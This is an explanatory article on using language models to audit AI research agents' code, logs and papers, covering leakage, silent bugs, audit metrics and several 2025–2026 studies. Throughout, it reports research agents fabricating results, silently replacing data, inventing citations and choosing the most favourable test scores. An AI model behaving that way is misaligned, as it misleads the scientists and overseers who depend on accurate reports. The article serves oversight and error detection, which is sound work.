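# Language models as auditors of machine-generated research code and experiment logs

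## What does a language-model auditor of research code and logs do?

A language-model auditor is a language model, alone or with tools, that looks for errors in another AI system's research. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Developers now build research agents by connecting language models to a command line and a file system and giving them whole research tasks. These agents write code, run experiments and report results with little human direction. The auditor checks an agent's work and returns a list of suspected errors, often with a verdict on whether the work should go ahead.

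A language-model auditor works on a folder of research agents' output, such as the shared workspace described in *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Separate agents in that system handled the idea, the plan, the experiment and the writing, and all of them stored their output in the workspace. The system ran in public for 417 hours and completed 166 papers on AI, about one every two and a half hours.

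### What a research agent leaves behind

Most people will read only the report. Everything else a run leaves behind, including code, data, result files and logs, is called an artifact. A log is the text and numbers that a program writes while it runs, such as the error rate after each round of training. A run usually also leaves a trace, which is a step-by-step record of the agent's messages, commands and command outputs.

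Systems differ in how much of this material they keep. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, requires the agent to file its plans before the experiments that use them, list each claim with its evidence, and supply a single command that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, save the state of the whole system at every query and keep the code under version control, so that a reader can inspect the files as they stood at any step. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, recommends logging everything. It reproduces the instruction for session records, which tells the agent to list the work completed, the decisions with their reasons and the exact file names, and never to overwrite an earlier entry. Such a record helps an auditor find its way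 around, but it is still the agent's own account and can be wrong in the same way as the report, so auditors also need the raw output of the programs.

A report can read well while the experiment behind it is wrong, because the agent writes the prose separately, from a results file that may contain wrong numbers. FARS compares the numbers in each manuscript with the stored results, but this confirms only that the agent copied them correctly. Mao (2026), in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, read one of the FARS papers alongside its code and called the paper "deceptively well-written". The program was supposed to send 27 tokens (units of text) to each of several parallel sub-networks in its second pass, but it sent 16, so some tokens were silently dropped.

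A reader who has only the manuscript cannot see a fault like that. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second review in which the reviewer also inspects the code and logs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) urges journals to require code and logs from anyone who submits AI-generated research.

A person can read all the code and logs from a small project, but this becomes impractical for larger ones. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a data-analysis system of the same name that runs for up to 12 hours and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Someone reading ten lines a minute without a pause would need 70 hours to get through the code, and more for the logs. Reading speed is only part of the difficulty, because many errors lie in the relation between two distant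 pieces of code, each of which looks fine by itself. Queen and colleagues also point out that scientists who must check tens of thousands of lines by hand gain little from delegating the work and directing the research at a high level.

### One project under audit

In an invented example, a group of biologists wants to know whether artificial background noise helps a program learn to recognise bird species by song. They give a research agent 10,000 short recordings, each labelled with its species. The agent makes a noisy copy of every recording, making 20,000 files in all. It then sets aside a tenth of the files as a test set, to measure the program's accuracy on new recordings, and another tenth as a validation set, to choose between versions of the program. It trains the program on the rest. For comparison, it trains a second program without the noisy copies. According to the agent's report,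 noise raises accuracy on the test set from 84.1% to 91.3%, averaged over five training runs.

The auditor receives the project folder and an instruction listing what counts as an error: code that departs from the method in the report, a number with no counterpart in the logs, or test recordings used in training. For every finding, the auditor must give a file, a line and evidence. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives its auditor file paths and an explicit list of defects instead of a persuasive summary from the agent that did the work. For the bird project, the auditor returns three findings.

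| Place | Finding | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepare.py, line 48 | The script divides the files into training, validation and test sets after it has made the noisy copies. A test recording can have a near-identical twin in the training set. | Line 31 makes the copies; line 48 divides all 20,000 files at random. | Blocking |
| report.md, line 112 | The report gives an average over five runs, but the logs cover three. | The three logs end with accuracies of 91.0%, 91.4% and 91.5%. | Advisory |
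| train.py, line 88 | The script keeps the version of the program that scores best on the test set. | The line uses a variable named test_loader. | Blocking |

One of the biologists checks the list of findings. The first is correct and undermines the main result, because the program was trained on copies of many test recordings and the comparison program was not. The finding about missing runs is also correct. The trace shows that the agent planned five runs and ran out of time after three. The last finding is a false alarm. Despite its name, the variable test_loader holds the validation set, which is meant for this purpose.

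Severity is a judgement, and another group might well treat the missing runs as a reason to stop. Systems also differ in who acts on a finding. Dong (2026) describes CrossAudit in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Its auditor grades each finding as a blocker or as advisory, and a fixed program derives the verdict. Blocked work goes back to the model that wrote it, for three rounds of revision by default. If only the auditor's opinion supports a blocker, the project's settings determine whether it stops the work outright or goes to a person. In Fujimura's system, the research agent receives the numbered findings and has two hours to respond and revise. Queen and colleagues leave the decision with the scientist, who can question the auditor before choosing the next hypothesis. The harm from a false alarm depends on who acts on it, since a person loses time and an agent that accepts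 it may change code that was already correct.

### Reading, running and fixed rules

The audit of the bird project required only reading. A read-only auditor can open and search files but cannot change them. Zhang and colleagues impose this restriction so that no reviewer silently alters the artifacts under review. Reading is well suited to finding errors of meaning, where each line of code is valid but the procedure as a whole is wrong. However, the auditor has to infer what the program would do. For example, it can conclude from the order of two steps that twins exist, but it can hardly tell how much they matter.

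An auditor that also runs code can test such a suspicion and measure the effect. In the bird project, it could count the twins and find that 1,611 of the 2,000 test files have one in the training set. It could then swap the two steps, train again and see the accuracy with noise fall to 84.6%, half a point above the comparison program. Simple re-execution, which means running the research code again and comparing its output with what the agent reported, would have achieved much less here. The error is in the scripts, so running them unchanged would again give something close to 91.3%. Running code also takes computing time. Because it puts the evidence at risk too, Queen and colleagues lock the original files of a run and make the auditor write to a separate folder.

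A deterministic check is a fixed program that tests a stated rule without using a model and always gives the same answer. In CrossAudit's settings for science, every number in a report must cite the file and passage it came from, and a program checks the number against that passage. One of Yang and colleagues' rules looks for a change that is negative in the logs but positive in the report, and another searches the code for scores typed in by hand. These checks take milliseconds and cost almost nothing. A rule that compares the stated number of runs with the number of log files would have produced the second finding on the biologists' list. A rule would catch the problem with the twins only if its author had anticipated that mistake.

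Many systems combine the methods. CrossAudit runs its deterministic checks first, and a failed check blocks the work regardless of the model's assessment. Dong calls a check's finding "verified", because anyone can rerun the check, and a model's finding only "raised".

### Names for the errors

The twins in the bird project are an instance of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training or the choice of a model and inflates its score. They are also a silent bug, an error that lets the program finish normally and produce a plausible but wrong result. A crash would have stopped the work and prompted the agent to look for the cause. Yang and colleagues encountered a silent bug in one of their own agent's scripts, which divided the errors for each segment of the data by the size of the entire data set. The program finished without reporting an error, but every measure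 of fit in the report was wrong.

Silent errors can also come from outside the agent's code. A developer writing for O'Reilly left an agent to improve a training script overnight. A linter, a tool that corrects code automatically, was running on the same machine and changed a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. The experiments ran and the numbers looked reasonable. The developer found the change in the logs only after progress stalled. An auditor with only the agent's saved versions of the code would probably have seen the intended value, which is a good reason to give it the logs too.

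Here, fabrication means a reported claim that the code, data or logs contradict, regardless of intent. The bird project's claim of "five runs" is an example. The agent may have written that sentence from its plan and never corrected it, but it still counts as fabrication, because an auditor can confirm the contradiction from the files and can seldom determine the motive.

Experimenters often test an auditor on planted flaws, which are errors they insert on purpose. Planted flaws are easy to score because the experimenters know where each one is, but they may differ from the errors agents really make. Natural flaws, the errors an agent makes by itself, are realistic by definition, but someone has to find them first. Any that are missed get treated as sound work in the test, so an auditor that correctly flags one is scored as raising a false alarm.

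### Measuring an auditor

Suppose an auditor examines 100 projects, of which 20 contain a serious flaw.

| | Flawed projects | Sound projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags the project | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Auditor passes the project | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flags (15 of 20, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound projects that it flags (8 of 80, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged projects that are flawed (15 of 23, or about 65%). The base rate is the share of audited projects that are flawed (20 of 100, or 20%), and it does not depend on the auditor's skill.

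A useless auditor can score well on any one of these figures. A program that flags all 100 projects without opening a file has 100% recall, and one that passes every project has a false-positive rate of zero. An auditor that flags only the most blatant case has perfect precision but misses the other 19 flawed projects. Precision also falls as flawed projects become rarer, even if the auditor doesn't change. Overall accuracy isn't much more useful, since a program that passes every project would be right 80 times out of 100.

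Recall and the false-positive rate should therefore be considered together. The two figures make up the auditor's operating point under given settings, and changing the settings can change both. For example, telling the auditor to report every slight doubt will tend to raise both figures. Dong accordingly gives the false-positive rate beside each recall figure.

The table counts projects, so an auditor gets credit for flagging a flawed project even if its reason is wrong. If the auditor of the bird project had raised only the false alarm about test_loader, that project would still count among the 15. A stricter method counts only individual findings that identify the actual error. Queen and colleagues score human reviewers this way, giving credit only when a reviewer names the specific claim that the experimenters had altered.

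## How often do auditors find flaws that people have identified?

Experimenters need a list of correct answers, called the ground truth, to score an auditor. We assumed that 20 of the 100 projects in the invented table were flawed. Nobody knows which real projects are flawed, so experimenters approximate the ground truth by having people label the work by hand, planting flaws themselves, running tests that the auditor cannot see, or having people check the auditor's flags. Their choice of method determines which figures they can measure.

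### Where the right answers come from

Hand labels come from people who read the report, code and logs and mark what is wrong. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven language models 33 scientific tasks that no one could complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with column headings but no data. Human annotators checked the reports and traces against a list of violations written in advance for each task, and found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs. Labels like these could be used to measure an auditor's recall and false-positive rate, although the study did not score an auditor. They are also unusually reliable, because the designers knew that an honest agent would have to give up. In ordinary research, labellers have to find the flaws without knowing in advance what to look for.

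Finding errors by hand is slow, so people often get help from models. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) draws on 2,790 traces of agents that answer difficult questions by gathering information from many sources. Experts read the full trace, check each error a model has proposed, and revise or add labels where necessary. Failed searches, tentative hypotheses and mistakes that the agent later corrected do not count as errors by themselves, so an auditor that reports every dead end will have many false alarms counted against it. The labels may also miss the kinds of errors that models tend to overlook, because models are unlikely to propose them to the experts. An auditor that overlooks the same errors may then not be penalized.

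To interpret recall on planted flaws, experimenters need to test the auditor on the clean original of each project as well as the faulty copy. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why, using a simulated support desk instead of research. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a fairly small language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. The model received exactly the same text for the clean runs, so these rates reflected only its general tendency to flag runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which here gives zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs.

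Research code can have many faults that the report's prose doesn't reveal. For example, a leak between the training and test data may change a number in the report without changing the prose. An auditor that reads only the report can still get some of these cases right without finding the fault, by being suspicious of everything.

Flaws can also be identified with hidden tests, which scientists write for a piece of code and experimenters run on the agent's solution without showing them to the auditor. These tests produce many labels with little effort and without relying on a model's judgment, so Dong uses them alongside re-execution and planted faults. But Dong also cites an expert audit of SciCode, a collection of programming problems with tests written by scientists, which found many specifications and tests that reject correct solutions. An auditor that rightly passes one of those solutions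 is recorded as having missed a flaw. Tests also check only what the code computes, so they cannot show whether the report describes it truthfully.

The remaining approach is to run the auditor first and have people check what it flags. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 15 papers from each of five research systems, in which human reviewers verified the flagged results. In the papers of one system, The AI Scientist v2, the reported score matched the recomputed score in only 5 of 12 cases. For four of the seven mismatches, the reviewers found that the model that wrote the paper had taken the most favourable score from a different stage of the experiment.

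Checking only the projects that an auditor flags measures its precision but not its recall. In the table of 100 projects, checking the 23 flagged ones would not reveal the five flawed projects among the 77 that the auditor passed. Reading a few of those 77 would hardly help, because a random sample of ten would contain fewer than one of the five on average. Measuring recall requires examining much of the work that the auditor passed.

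### An auditor for two AI scientist systems

Luo and colleagues combined hand labels with planted flaws. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research task from the first idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a problem to keep the systems from relying on results from their training data. In this problem, a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to design a method for predicting whether a row would be accepted, test it and write it up.

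One of the four types of flaw the study looked for was inappropriate benchmark selection. A benchmark is a standard dataset on which researchers compare methods. The researchers offered the systems 20 datasets of graded difficulty, under meaningless names and in random order, and told them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47.1% of the time when it could see the best previous score for each dataset, and 18.0% when it could not.

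Another flaw is post-hoc selection bias, which means trying several versions and reporting the one that does best on the test data. Both systems pick their best experiment with an internal scoring step that has access to the test results. The researchers gave this step five candidates and reversed their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials. It had never chosen that candidate before the reversal.

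The researchers found no clear case of the other two types, data leakage and metric misuse (here, reporting whichever measure of success looks best). However, both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset without mentioning it in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 also reported 100% accuracy in three runs where errors in the labels should have limited accuracy to 80% or 70%.

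The researchers planted flaws that did not occur naturally so that they could test the auditor on them. For leakage, they edited the code so that the training set included the test set, and changed the logs to match. The benchmark and selection flaws occurred naturally. For each type of flaw, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and labelled them by hand.

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It received the task description, the paper, the code, the logs and four written rules about one type of flaw. It then answered yes or no and cited its evidence. This was easier than auditing the bird project, because the auditor was always told which flaw to look for.

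| Type of flaw | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor's accuracy was 51.4%, about what a coin toss would achieve.

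Even with access to all the material, the auditor missed roughly one flaw in five and flagged three in ten sound projects. It did best on leakage, probably because the rules for leakage concern facts that a line of code can settle, such as whether the program used test data in training. The planted leaks were also blatant. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leakage can be subtler, as when researchers repeatedly adjust a method after looking at its test score, so the 83% recall may not hold for such cases.

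Benchmark selection has no such line of code. Under its rules, the auditor checks whether the system ignored harder datasets "without justification" and whether the results look suspiciously good. Any choice of four datasets from 20 leaves out 16, some of them harder, so a suspicious reader can object to a reasonable project. The auditor answered yes in 129 of the 200 cases. Benchmark selection therefore has the highest recall in the table, but its recall exceeds its false-positive rate by only 45 percentage points, compared with 61 for leakage.

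Post-hoc selection bias has the smallest gap, at 40 points. To detect it, the auditor has to compare the paper with the records of several experiments, including ones the paper never mentions. In the published version, the prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, which looks like a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, a corrected prompt might raise its recall above 67%.

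In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published a revised study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It adds a fifth type of flaw, the undisclosed replacement or alteration of data, which they had found while looking for leakage. Accuracy with logs and code is higher in the revised study, at 81.5%, but the set of cases also changed and the overall significance test has a sample size of 200, so the rise does not show that auditors have improved. The researchers also caution against treating their program as a general auditor, because people wrote its rules for these specific flaws.

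### What human reviewers found in the FARS papers

The flaws in that study came from one artificial problem, and half of the flaw types had to be planted. The 166 papers from the FARS deployment cover 67 topics in AI, and all their flaws occurred naturally. To review these papers, Tang and colleagues chose 88 volunteers from 583 applicants, most of them doctoral students, and 55 of those chosen delivered 282 usable reviews of 140 papers.

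The reviewers rated the papers on a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance at a conference. The average rating was 3.17, and nobody gave more than a 6. Only 16 papers averaged 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. An automated reviewer that scored the FARS papers for a comparison with other systems gave them a higher average, 5.00.

Each review also included what Tang and colleagues call an AI Integrity Audit, which human volunteers carried out. The volunteers had access to the code, experiment logs and raw output, and were asked to check the paper's claims against these for eight kinds of problem. They recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews (16.7%), affecting 39 papers (27.9%). Violations were concentrated in the lowest-rated work, with one recorded in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a rating of 0, compared with 2.0% of those that gave a 6.

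Many reviewers described a problem without recording a violation. Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the written comments, and it found at least one of the eight problems in 124 reviews (44.0%).

| Problem | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews that record a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Internal contradictions | 37 | 19 |
| Faults of language or reasoning | 31 | 4 |
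| Methods or baselines that do not exist | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False novelty | 5 | 1 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the most serious problems, such as numbers with no source and methods missing from the code, are "reliably caught". The table supports the narrower claim that reviewers who noticed a missing method nearly always treated it as a violation (20 of 22 cases). It is unknown how many missing methods the reviewers overlooked, because nobody planted such flaws or re-examined the papers with more time.

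The reviewers may have missed some violations. They reported 47 across 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers have a violation from only one reviewer. Some of these papers had only one reviewer, but for others, another reviewer with the same files may have seen nothing wrong or thought the problem too minor to record. The 27.9% share is therefore best read as a rough minimum for problems that a volunteer could find, though some of the reported violations may be mistaken.

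In 74.5% of the FARS reviews, the reviewer reported using a language model, mostly to polish the text or summarise the paper. Tang and colleagues did not use the reviews to score an auditor, so they indicate how common visible problems are but provide no recall figure for a model.

### Newer auditors and expert labels

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, scored an auditor against people's labels of naturally occurring flaws. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks and withheld the papers' conclusions. Eight combinations of a language model and the software that runs it each attempted every task, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

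Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. One pattern might be a report that describes a method the logs show the agent never ran. Three experts then independently labelled 50 of the runs. They compared their labels and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

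The auditor was itself an agent that could open all the artifacts and execute code. It had to go through every stage of the research in turn and support each finding with a log line, a file name or an exact number. A separate program rejected analyses with too little evidence and had the auditor redo them. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 received only the trace, in a single request.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
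|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with all artifacts | 85.4% | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, trace only, one request | 70.2% | 63.5% | 84.6% |

These figures count patterns within runs, whereas Luo and colleagues counted whole projects. If every pairing of a run with a pattern counts once towards accuracy, the table implies that an average run contained about 11 of the 45 patterns. The agent found almost nine of them, missed two, and added one or two that the experts had not marked. Its false-positive rate is roughly 4%, against 9% for the single request. Neither rate is comparable with the 30% in the earlier study, because most of the 45 patterns are absent from any given run and many are easy to rule out. With one or two mistaken findings per run, the agent could also flag a large share of any flawless projects.

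Fei and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage to its access to the artifacts. This is plausible, since a trace may not contain the final state of every file. But the agent also had a detailed procedure, rules against common misjudgements and a second attempt whenever its analysis was weak. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of access to the artifacts.

The agent's score may also be somewhat too high. The rules against misjudgements came from earlier rounds of labelling, some of which may have used the same 50 runs. A language model also helped decide whether the auditor's findings matched the experts'. The experts agreed less with each other about failures of judgement, such as not questioning a doubtful approach, than about contradictions between the report and a file. Even so, the result is encouraging, because the flaws occurred naturally, the tasks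 were varied and the auditor had to look for 45 things at once.

Other tests have produced much lower figures. Dong cites a 2026 study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. Dong also cites a 2025 study by Son and colleagues, which gave models only the manuscripts and asked them to find errors serious enough to require a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and no more than 6.1% of any model's flags were correct. The models were older and had less material, but the task was also more open, because a manuscript can be wrong in many ways and the models had no list of patterns to check.

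Open-ended searches are hard for people as well. On a benchmark of nine machine-learning codebases with planted flaws, people assisted by models did slightly worse than the best model, which reached an AUROC of 0.77. That score means the model would rate a random flawed codebase as more suspicious than a random sound one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

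## Which silent bugs can a model detect by reading the code?

Unlike a crash, a silent bug is a fault only relative to what the program should have computed. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test can find every silent bug, because the correct output depends on the function, the input and the context. An auditor reading code therefore needs a reference to compare it with, and the reference it needs depends on the bug.

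| What the auditor needs to see | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One line, or its absence | The program never sets a seed for its random numbers. | A second run gives different results. |
| Several places in the code | The program scales the data before it sets aside the test set. | Information from the test data reaches the training. |
| The code and the stated method | The paper gives one formula for the loss (the quantity that training reduces) and the code uses another. | The results belong to a different method. |
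| The data | A column contains both metres and centimetres. | Correct code produces a wrong answer. |

Even a missing seed can take some searching to detect. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and setting it makes a run repeatable. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a published voice-synthesis program that accepts a seed from the user but never passes it to the generator. Researchers who rerun the program with the same seed get a different split of the data, with no warning. No single line is wrong, so an auditor has to find where the user enters the seed and then notice that no later code uses it.

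### Leakage between two valid lines

Data leakage often comes from the order of steps. The Python code below prepares a table of measurements, `X`, and the matching answers, `y`. It scales each column of `X` by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes columns in different units comparable.

```python
scaler = StandardScaler()
X_scaled = scaler.fit_transform(X)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_scaled, y)
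```

The second line computes the means and standard deviations from every row, including the rows that the third line sets aside for testing. Suppose a column holds 2, 4 and 6 in the training rows and 20 in the only test row. The program subtracts 8, the mean of all four numbers, instead of 4, the mean of the training rows, so the test row changes the training data. The fix is to split the data first and compute the statistics from the training rows alone.

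```python
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
scaler = StandardScaler()
X_train = scaler.fit_transform(X_train)
X_test = scaler.transform(X_test)
```

With thousands of rows, the two means would hardly differ, so this leak might do little harm. The same mistake does much more damage when the step before the split keeps only the columns that best predict the answer, because the program then uses the test answers to choose its inputs.

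*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that looks for three kinds of leakage. The first is preprocessing leakage, as in the scaling example. The second is overlap leakage, where the same or closely related records appear in both the training and test sets, like the twins in the bird project. The third is multi-test leakage, where the program evaluates on the test set repeatedly, for example to choose between versions.

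Rule-based tools can find some of this leakage by following each variable from one call to the next. Samsonau cites one with 93% precision and concedes that such tools are currently more precise for the kinds of leakage they target. But they cover few kinds of mistake, and someone has to program each new rule and update it as Python and its libraries change.

### Prepared questions for a small model

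Samsonau's scicode-lint is a linter that uses a language model instead of fixed rules. It reports suspected mistakes but does not correct them. Large models from Anthropic wrote its 66 patterns in advance. Each pattern has a question about one kind of mistake, references to the relevant documentation, and at least three faulty and three correct test files. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model running on a single graphics card, then answers the questions about a user's code.

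To find scaling bugs, the model checks whether the program computes its scaling statistics from data that include test samples. Its instructions are to look for `fit_transform` before the split, and they list cases that are not bugs, such as statistics loaded from a settings file. Checking a file against all 66 patterns takes one to three minutes. The tool skips files much longer than 1,000 lines. It examines each file separately, so it cannot connect a scaling step in one file with a split in another.

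The small model gives the right answer 97.7% of the time on the patterns' own test files, but much less often on other code.

| Code under test | Who judged the findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted bugs | A large model | 58% | 85% |
| Public notebooks, preprocessing leakage | People, through earlier labels | 65% | 100% |
| Public notebooks, multi-test leakage | People, through earlier labels | 80% | 18% |
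| Code from 38 scientific papers, also used to improve the patterns | A large model | 62% | Not measured |
| Code from 17 other papers | A large model | 54% | Not measured |

The tool found none of the overlap leakage in the notebooks, so it would probably have missed the twins in the bird project. Preprocessing leakage is recognisable because it consists of a few common functions in the wrong order. Overlap can come from any line that copies, joins or resamples records, so the auditor has to work out what that line does to the data.

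The notebook results may also overstate how well models detect preprocessing leakage in published research code. Among the 38 papers, only 5 of the 21 findings that the tool rated critical, a class that includes data leakage, were correct. Samsonau attributes the generally lower performance on real code to abstractions and varied library use that the short test files lack. On the 17 other papers, precision was 67% for findings about reproducibility and 11% for findings about training.

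Three rounds of rewriting the questions cut false alarms on the 38 papers from 408 to 45, but also cut correct findings from 116 to 85. For example, the pattern for unrepeatable calculations on graphics cards at first flagged all code that used such a card. Its revised question requires evidence that the code trains a model.

### A wrong denominator

A list of patterns helps only with mistakes its makers anticipated. The denominator bug in Yang and colleagues' collection is harder to anticipate. It corrupted the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of how far a fitted curve lies from the data. Calculating it means adding up the squared errors, dividing by the number of points and taking the square root. The script divided each segment's sum by the size of the entire data set instead of the number of points in that segment.

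In an invented version of the bug, the data set has 90 points in two segments:

```python
n = len(y)
for start, end in segments:
    residuals = y[start:end] - fitted[start:end]
    rmse = np.sqrt(np.sum(residuals**2) / n)
```

The last line should divide by `end - start`, the number of points in the segment.

| | Points | Sum of squared errors | Correct RMSE | RMSE with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
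| Segment A | 10 | 90 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Segment B | 80 | 320 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

For segment A, the correct calculation is the square root of 90/10, which is 3.0, but the script computes the square root of 90/90 and gets 1.0. The bug makes the fit look better than it is for every segment, especially the shortest ones. Here the curve fits segment B better, but segment A would look better in the report.

The faulty line looks like the textbook formula, where `n` is the number of points. A reader sees the error only by remembering that `n` was set before the loop and refers to all the data.

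Yang and colleagues gave the real project to three auditors. Claude Sonnet approved it in all six readings. Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, blocked it in all six, and OpenAI's Codex command-line agent blocked it in all three. The deterministic checks passed the project because its numbers matched its logs and its code broke none of their rules.

One bug is not enough to show which model is the better auditor. The collection has only 16 projects, seven of them defective, and the denominator bug is one of two natural flaws. All three auditors caught the five planted flaws in every reading, so a test with only planted flaws would have shown no difference between them. Sonnet's six identical verdicts also show that an auditor's consistency is weak evidence that the code is sound.

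### When the code departs from the paper

An auditor can recognise incorrect RMSE code because RMSE has a standard definition. A new method is often defined only in the paper that introduces it, so the auditor has to compare the code with that paper.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, tested 22 models on this task. They collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from GitHub issues and reproducibility papers, and had GPT-5 create another 543, nearly all by altering code. In one example, the paper describes a network that scales and shifts its internal values by two computed quantities, but the code first forces both quantities into the range between 0 and 1, a step the paper doesn't mention.

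The collection covers only meaningful departures from the method a paper describes. It excludes ordinary bugs, settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine engineering details. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models can detect faults like the wrong denominator.

Each model received the paper and the code in a single prompt and listed the mismatches it found. Another model decided whether any of them matched the known mismatch. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial ones, but it had an advantage because it had created them.

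Models most easily noticed when the code lacked a step described in the paper. They had more trouble when the code performed a step differently, and the most trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper omitted. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute this to the different roles of the two texts. A paper works as a checklist because everything it describes should be in the code. Code contains many details that no paper needs to mention, so an auditor starting from the code must decide which ones matter.

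Although recall was low, most of the models' findings were correct. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' findings that matched no known mismatch. They judged 94.1% of these findings correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.7% for GPT-5 and 67.0% for GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model. Many were mismatches that no one had reported. Adding the significant ones to the list of known mismatches brought the total to 129, of which each model found between 41% and 56%. These shares may be too high, because the list omits mismatches that all three models and the original reports missed.

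When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as before, so they relied on more than comparing the paper with the code. Code folders often contain a summary of the paper, and a model may remember a well-known paper from its training. Most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, as would be expected if they relied partly on memory. Research agents produce new papers that no auditor can have seen in training, so the average result may overstate how well these models would do on them.

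*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later raised recall on the same 92 mismatches. GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of them when it worked alone. The study then divided the work between several agents running on the same model. One agent lists claims from the paper, and another looks for them in the code. A second pair starts from notable parts of the code and searches the paper for a description of them.

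| GPT-5.4 working as | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| The same, with negotiation and filters | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Searching in both directions found more mismatches but produced many more false alarms. Some occurred when a paper's description allowed several reasonable implementations, but an agent assumed one and reported any other as a mismatch. In the full system, an agent with access to the paper corrects such assumptions, and the code agent checks again, for up to two rounds.

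Other false alarms concerned details that the paper had no reason to mention, so the filters check whether a piece of code matters to the paper. For example, code that stores numbers at lower precision is essential to a paper about shrinking models but incidental to one about a new network design. The full system used only 7% more text than the single agent.

The increase from 46.7% to 80.4% comes from more than the newer model and the division of labour. Liu and colleagues also used a different model to decide which findings matched, and their agents could search the code with tools. They ran the system on 20 recent conference papers as well, where it reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, while the single agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. This test measured precision but not recall.

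### Auditing one step of a scientific program

CrossAudit requires the model that writes the code and the model that audits it to come from different companies, and it won't start if its settings name the same company for both. The author model stores its work in a Git repository, and the auditor reads one fixed version. If the author model revises blocked work, the system rejects changes outside the files under audit and alerts the auditor to deleted checks or skipped tests. An approved version gets a receipt that identifies the work, the auditor's rules and the findings, so an outsider can confirm that they belong together.

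Besides a study of reported results, Dong tested the auditor on scientific code and on data. For the code test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to problems from SciCode, which divides research problems into steps and supplies tests for each. The tests identified 81 defective steps, and Dong drew 150 of the correct ones for comparison. An auditor from OpenAI read each step eight times. It received the description, the scientific background and the code, but not the tests. A step counted as flagged if any reading produced a blocker.

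| Task as described to the auditor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole research problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| The single step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

In the first version, the auditor flagged more than two thirds of the correct steps. It sometimes objected that the code did not solve the whole problem, which was true but irrelevant, because the author model had been asked for only one step. Dong then rewrote the task without changing the code, naming the step's function as the work to audit, presenting the whole problem as background and telling the auditor not to expect the earlier functions.

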